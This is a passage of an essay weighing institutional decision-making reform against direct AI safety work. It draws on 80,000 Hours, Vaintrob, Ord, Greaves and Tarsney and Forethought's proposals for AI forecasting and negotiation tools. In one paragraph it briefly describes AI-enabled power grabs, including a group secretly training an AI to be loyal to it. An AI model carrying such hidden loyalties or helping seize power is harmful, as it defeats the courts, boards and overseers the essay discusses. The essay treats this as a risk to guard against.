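Helping institutions achieve their aims more effectively is good only if those aims are good. In a 2021 post recommended by 80,000 Hours, Lizka Vaintrob therefore separates two kinds of IIDM. Value-neutral work improves how institutions decide without trying to change their aims or choosing institutions with good ones, for example by developing a forecasting tool for anyone to use. Value-oriented work tries to improve an institution's aims or helps only institutions whose aims are already good.

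Vaintrob's rough model multiplies the two:

benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

The effect of better decisions depends partly on an institution's power and its value alignment, which is how well its aims fit everyone's wellbeing. Suppose a public health agency scores +0.8 for alignment and a company that wants to build more factory farms scores −0.8. If both improve their decision quality from 5 to 6, the agency's benefit (alignment times decision quality) rises from 4 to 4.8. The company's harm rises by the same amount, so a tool that helped both equally would do no good overall.

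One defence of value-neutral work is that most institutions are fairly benign, since they exist to benefit someone and many add to economic growth. Vaintrob finds this plausible, but worries that a few very harmful institutions could outweigh the rest, and knows of no analysis that settles the question.

Another defence is that well-meaning institutions will adopt the tools first. Vaintrob doubts this, having seen harmful organisations that are efficient and quick to use new technology, and well-meaning ones that are slow. Someone who helped write the Effective Institutions Project's framework replied that the professional world is so divided that new tools mostly spread among people who already know each other, as seems to have happened with Metaculus. That may be true of an obscure tool, but a really successful one will become widely known.

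Value-oriented work can also backfire. Vaintrob imagines an animal welfare group so clumsy that its campaigns turn the public against whatever it supports. If it switched to a more important cause, it would do more damage. It is also unclear who should decide which aims are good. Moss and colleagues included "EA alignment" (agreement with effective altruist values) in their definition of IIDM, and most of the 43 people who later commented on the definition disliked that part. Many feared it would put outsiders off, and some thought reformers should work towards an institution's own preferences. The second objection seems reasonable, at least for an elected government, which is supposed to answer to its voters.

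### Choosing which institutions to help

The Effective Institutions Project tries to address the problem by estimating how much good an institution could do before deciding whether to help it. For existential risk, it multiplies several estimates. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening this century, and an institution could influence a tenth of that risk. A serious effort to improve the institution's decisions would remove a fifth of that tenth, but half of the improvement would happen anyway. The effort would then lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5), or one chance in 5,000. When the project assesses a particular plan, it also estimates the chance that the institution will use its new skills to help its own people at everyone else's expense, which is more or less Vaintrob's worry.

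The Effective Institutions Project then applied this method widely. It started with a list of 1,207 institutions, asked experts for nominations, and profiled 41. Seven ranked in the top ten both for improving wellbeing over the next decade and for reducing existential risk over the next century: Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President, the US National Security Council and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. The top ten accounted for more than 70% of the estimated opportunity to reduce existential risk.

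The project estimated that spending $100 million a year on well-designed efforts might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk over the century, but warned readers not to take its numbers literally. That warning is clearly right, because the whole exercise took 250 to 300 hours, or about seven hours per institution at most, and people with no special knowledge of the institution wrote 24 of the 41 profiles. The finding that a few institutions matter far more than the rest is easier to believe than any of the figures, and is a good reason for reformers not to offer the same training to everyone.

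But an influential institution may not have good aims. Few reformers would want to make the Politburo better at everything it does. The project suggests working with the Politburo on issues such as climate change, pandemics and AI safety, where the welfare of Chinese citizens is clearly at stake, and thinks people in China are better placed to do this. In effect, this means trying to improve particular decisions rather than the whole institution.

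This is a sensible answer to Vaintrob's objection, but harder to apply to a company like OpenAI. Better judgement might make its leaders more careful with dangerous AI systems or help them build such systems sooner. A reformer would need to know which decisions they were improving, and a general course in forecasting wouldn't give them much control over that.

### If these methods work, why doesn't everyone use them?

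80,000 Hours takes seriously the objection that companies should already be paying for anything that helps them make better decisions, since bad decisions lose them money. Many industries already use tools from decision science, and consultancies sell training in them. Economists proposed prediction markets decades ago, but few institutions rely on them, which could be a sign that they don't help much.

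80,000 Hours replies that the law held prediction markets back, because the US usually treated betting on them with real money as illegal gambling. That explanation is weaker now. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the markets are now a multi-billion-dollar industry. Their growth doesn't show that governments take the prices into account.

The market objection also counts against charitable spending on ordinary forecasting tools, but hardly at all against reforming how governments treat rare disasters. Companies can profit from predicting next quarter's sales, and AI developers have a strong incentive to build better forecasters. But nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, and no customer pays a government to consider people who don't exist yet.

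The other doubt is that bureaucracies resist change. New methods take time and money immediately, while their benefits are distant and hard to demonstrate. They can also threaten people's careers, because an official who writes "highly probable" can always claim to have meant 70%, whereas numerical forecasts can eventually be scored for accuracy, for example with a Brier score. 80,000 Hours thinks that overcoming these barriers may matter more than inventing better techniques, and suggests that reformers work inside an institution to learn what its staff want and what stops them.

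It also suggests showing decision-makers that the techniques will help them achieve goals they already have. This is probably the best way to get a new method adopted, but it raises Vaintrob's problem again. A defence ministry will be much more willing to adopt forecasts that help it win wars than a method that would lead it to decide against starting one.

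## Should effort go to broad reform or directly to AI?

Toby Ord thinks neglectedness is a strong reason to direct careers and donations to targeted work. According to the EA Forum entry, he points out in *The Precipice* that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. He argues that this gap is large enough that people who disagree a good deal about the merits of the two approaches should still prefer targeted work.

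### How neglected is institutional reform?

Ord's argument relies on diminishing returns. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so that each 1% increase in an area's spending does about the same amount of good. If an area has importance w and already receives S dollars, its total benefit is w × ln(S), and one more dollar adds about w/S. Suppose targeted work gets $100 million a year and broad work gets $1 trillion, which is 10,000 times as much. Another $1 million would increase targeted spending by 1% but broad spending by only 0.0001%. It would do equal good in both areas only if broad work were 10,000 times as important.

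Returns might diminish more slowly than that. If the value of an extra dollar fell only with the square root of spending, broad work would have to be 100 times as important (√10,000 = 100). That is still a large multiple, so Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as broad work. A gap of tens of thousands presumably includes much of ordinary government spending on things like education and science. But hiring another primary school teacher leaves just as many opportunities to study whether ministers act on forecasts. A reformer who wants to study this should ask how many people already do.

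Very few people seem to work on either improving institutional decision-making (IIDM) or AI alignment and control. 80,000 Hours guesses that 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of IIDM it finds most promising, "depending on how you count". 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and control means preventing them from doing serious harm if they don't.) The IIDM figure seems to date from about early 2023 and the AI figure from the second half of 2025 or later, so both may be out of date.

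If these numbers are right, the best IIDM work is between one and ten times as neglected as AI safety. Assuming logarithmic returns, it would need to be only between a tenth as important and equally important for extra work on it to do as much good as extra AI safety work, rather than 10,000 times as important. The required importance falls by a factor of at least 10,000 only because we counted a different group of people.

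The right comparison depends on the job, because a great many people campaign against corruption in general but hardly any run controlled trials of forecasting in ministries. Having few people in a field isn't always a good sign, though. 80,000 Hours points out that people with a stake in how an institution makes decisions may resist reform, which could be one reason so few try it.

Benjamin Todd, then the head of 80,000 Hours, told Koehler and colleagues in 2020 that many longtermists would think it reasonable to spend 10% of the effective altruism community's resources on broad, urgent work, but that the actual share was much less than a couple of percent. Koehler replied that people outside the community already do a lot of this work, for example by trying to prevent wars. Todd agreed that preventing war between great powers isn't especially neglected. He thought the same might be true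 of designing institutions to provide global public goods, but said that designing them would probably reduce many existential risks at once.

### Lasting reform and better foresight

Being neglected doesn't make a reform worth pursuing if its effects soon fade. Greaves and Tarsney consider whether people could permanently improve political institutions, and find the case very uncertain. They can imagine this working if liberal democracy, totalitarian surveillance and rule by a small, rich elite could each still spread across the world and then last. A small push now might then decide which one we get.

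But people have been trying to influence institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. Greaves and Tarsney also see no clear mechanism that would make an improvement last, whereas extinction is obviously permanent. Nobody can estimate the value of such work objectively. They suggest it may be best to start fairly confident that any one choice barely affects the long-term future, and to change that view very little in response to weak evidence. They acknowledge that a decision not to fund this work would rest on equally subjective probabilities.

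They are more positive about institutional work that reduces existential risk in the next few decades, because it doesn't have to last. If better decisions prevent an engineered pandemic in 2040, it doesn't matter much whether the institution that made them still exists in 2140. Greaves and Tarsney think improving the decisions of powerful institutions would presumably reduce these risks. But such work also has large near-term benefits, so governments and foundations already pay for much of it.

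They think long-term forecasting and collective foresight are an exception, and call this work "quite neglected". Society could train more professional forecasters, choose better questions for them and use their forecasts. The forecasters might estimate when AGI will arrive, who will build it and how quickly it will improve after that. Greaves and Tarsney find it highly plausible that longtermists should give higher priority to some indirect work of this kind.

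This support is weaker than it may sound. Greaves and Tarsney mainly ask whether an intervention's effects on the far future do more good than the best ways of helping people now, such as handing out bed nets. An intervention can pass that test and still do much less good than AI safety research. Forecasters also have a good record only on questions that resolve fairly soon, so it isn't clear how much extra money could improve foresight.

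Greaves and Tarsney also point out that many people can't choose freely between causes. A transport minister can't give the transport budget to AI safety researchers, because the government or the courts would stop it. The minister could still ask for better forecasts, or consider costs that arrive after the next election. The case for working directly on AI is strongest for donors and people choosing a career, who can redirect their money or time, and much weaker for an official with fifteen years' experience in a finance ministry.

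### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours mostly advises people who can choose what to work on. In the 2020 conversation, Todd described how different kinds of longtermist might plan their careers. Patient longtermists would build movements, research priorities, or earn money to invest for later. People who expect a decisive event soon but don't know what it will be might learn widely useful skills and move when they recognise the event, or they could specialise in something with many uses, such as international relations. People who think they know what the danger is would work on it directly.

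Todd thought the community should spread its effort across all these approaches, but he gave only a little weight to the broad, urgent one. He found targeted work on existential risk most convincing, followed by patient longtermism. These were his personal views, not official advice.

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* offers three options: work on a risk directly, work on a risk factor such as great power conflict, or go "meta" by improving society's general ability to handle risks. Improving institutional decision-making belongs to the meta option. 80,000 Hours guesses that work on risk factors usually reduces existential risk less than direct work does, partly because more people are already interested in risk factors, but says this isn't a firm rule.

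The IIDM profile gives the example of someone who thinks climate change is by far the most urgent problem and blames it on people's bias towards the near term. Even if they found a way to reduce that bias, they might struggle to get anyone to use it on climate policy. 80,000 Hours thinks they would probably do better to research how to cut emissions or to develop green technology, unless nobody can solve the problem without first improving how people make decisions about it.

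This is good advice, and it applies to AI too. Someone who thinks AI is far more dangerous than anything else shouldn't spend ten years making a government better at everything. But the exception could be important, because if governments are ignoring good safety research, more research won't help much until somebody changes how they make decisions.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well (Bowerman, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). It considered it plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030, and planned to write very little new material on unrelated subjects. It would judge new work by how much it helps make AI go better, rather than by how closely it relates to AI, so institutional reform could still qualify.

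One reader, Rocky, replied that the change would make it harder for people to enter other important areas. Rocky argued that if transformative AI is only five years away, the world needs experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. 80,000 Hours agreed that such work was valuable, but thought its own extra effort would do more good on AI.

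Three months later, in June 2025, 80,000 Hours took IIDM off its list of the world's most pressing problems, along with building effective altruism and global priorities research. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that all three are ways of getting better at solving other problems, and that ranking them beside pandemics or AI had confused readers. 80,000 Hours removed them for "simplicity and clarity". It still considers them very important, and notes that its own strategy is also to help solve other problems indirectly.

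The removal is therefore poor evidence that IIDM has become less valuable. The IIDM profile itself is better evidence of doubt. In it, 80,000 Hours had already expressed "some scepticism" that the area was as pressing as better-defined problems, because the people it consulted disagreed so much about what to do.

The same update added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. A small group, perhaps inside a company or government, could use advanced AI to take control and keep it. Preventing this is partly a technical problem, since someone could secretly train an AI system to be loyal to them. But it also requires courts, legislatures and company boards that can stop such a group, so reforming institutions is a way of working directly on this danger from AI.

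### Is there enough time?

Many institutional reforms are slow. Wales passed its future generations law in 2015 and still had not seen system-wide change ten years later, and John and MacAskill expected an upper house to take decades or centuries. If AGI arrives in 2030, a reform that starts working in 2040 may be too late to affect how people handle it.

All the major forecasts of the time until AGI have become much shorter, although forecasters define AGI in different ways. 80,000 Hours reports that the median estimate on Metaculus fell from 50 years in 2020 to five. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 13 years earlier than in the same survey a year before.

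Suppose there is a 50% chance of AGI within five years and an 80% chance within ten. A reform that takes five years then has a 50% chance of being ready first, and one that takes ten years has a 20% chance. If a reform were useless unless it was ready before AGI, the slower one would have to do two and a half times as much good to be equally worthwhile.

Short timelines should also change how quickly people spend their money. Todd cited a model by the economist Philip Trammell in which a donor who considers the next century unusually influential gives away a couple of percent of their money each year, perhaps one percentage point more than a patient donor. A donor who thinks the next decade is unusually influential gives more like 10%. So expecting AGI within a few years has much bigger practical consequences than thinking that this century is important.

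Lack of time is a strong objection to creating new chambers of parliament and to reforms that take decades, but a weak one to faster reforms. A ministry could start using forecasts within months, and a company could take a year to change how its board approves dangerous projects. Some direct work on AI is also slow. A student who starts a five-year PhD in AI safety today may finish after the most important decisions have been made.

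Institutions may still matter after AGI arrives. If AI fits a century of research progress into a decade, governments will have to make decisions in months that used to take years, so they would need to be more competent than they are now. And if AI allows whoever is in power to stay there, it would provide the mechanism of persistence that Greaves and Tarsney couldn't find. Short timelines therefore make the current state of institutions more important, though they also leave less time to improve it.

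### AI tools for better decisions

Using AI may be one way to improve decisions quickly. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes speeding up the development of AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation, and for addressing particular dangers. Its authors are Owen Cotton-Barratt and Lizka Vaintrob, whose earlier post on improving institutional decision-making warned that better decisions can also help harmful institutions.

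Suppose two countries would each slow down AI development if they could trust the other to do the same. An AI negotiator could search a huge number of possible agreements for one that both prefer to racing. Each side could give it confidential information that the other would never see. An AI inspector could check that both were keeping the agreement, without leaking either side's technical secrets. These tools might let both governments act on concerns they already have, without either having to become more farsighted.

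Forethought accepts that companies will eventually build most valuable AI tools, and doubts that anyone could bring an important one forward by decades. Its case depends on getting them built months or a few years sooner. Countries have a chance to agree on limits if inspectors are ready three months before a dangerous new capability arrives, but that chance may be gone three months afterwards. People could speed up the development of valuable tools by collecting data on past mistakes, designing tests for developers to aim at, making software that officials find easy to use, or persuading AI companies to devote more computing power to this work.

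Trust also takes time to build, which is a reason to start before the tools are very good. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) suggests that people may find it easier to agree on a method before they know which side of a controversy it will favour. Developers can help people judge a forecasting system fairly by training it only on information from before a certain date, then testing it on what happened afterwards. If the system has already produced an unpopular conclusion on a topic such as immigration, people who disagree with it will have a reason to reject even a good test.

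Forethought thinks about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on AI tools now, and that more than half might do so later. It argues that this work is easier to join than politics, where people compete for influence over a small number of decisions. 80,000 Hours is more cautious in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It only "sometimes" recommends the area, because there are few jobs, nobody is sure which projects are best, and some could do harm. It would like perhaps a few hundred more people to try.

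In the short run, the two recommendations are closer than they look. If the field has one or two thousand people, 30% of them is 300 to 600. The recommendations mainly disagree about what should happen next, since 80,000 Hours wants to see whether the first few hundred people succeed before recommending the work more widely.

One objection, as with ordinary forecasting tools, is that companies will build these anyway. 80,000 Hours agrees that commercial incentives reduce the value of charitable work, but says they leave gaps. Banks will pay for interest rate forecasts, for example, but there is much less money in helping people reason about ethics. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that work done outside companies might displace commercial work, or become obsolete when better models arrive, as older translation software did after deep learning. It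 recommends investing in things that should outlast a single model, such as good datasets.

The objection is strongest for forecasting accuracy. Getting governments to use forecasts, or building inspection tools that rival countries would both accept, looks much less likely to happen without help.

The tools could also make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. A system that excels at forecasting may also be better at planning, and a successful product could attract more investment. 80,000 Hours replies that a small project makes little difference beside the billions of dollars companies already spend, and that people can choose safer projects such as fact-checking. Forethought notes that negotiation tools seem peripheral to core AI progress and might slow it slightly by drawing talented people away. These replies work well for small projects with narrow uses, but less well for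 automated research, where progress in one field could easily spread to others. Forethought would count any speed-up there as a harm.

Misuse is the hardest objection to answer. 80,000 Hours thinks that truly malicious people are uncommon, and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings or failures to cooperate. Even if that is right, a few powerful and harmful users could outweigh the rest, which is also Vaintrob's worry about institutions. People can also harm others without malice, as when two companies use a negotiation tool to find a deal that suits them both at their customers' expense. Forethought itself warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats.

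80,000 Hours suggests making the tools widely available so that no group gets a dangerous advantage. That would help, but the most powerful groups will probably still get the best versions first. A government could buy a forecasting system in secret and use it to plan a war. It may be safer to begin with tools that work only if rivals agree to use them, such as monitoring technology for arms inspections, though a government could still use that technology on its own citizens.
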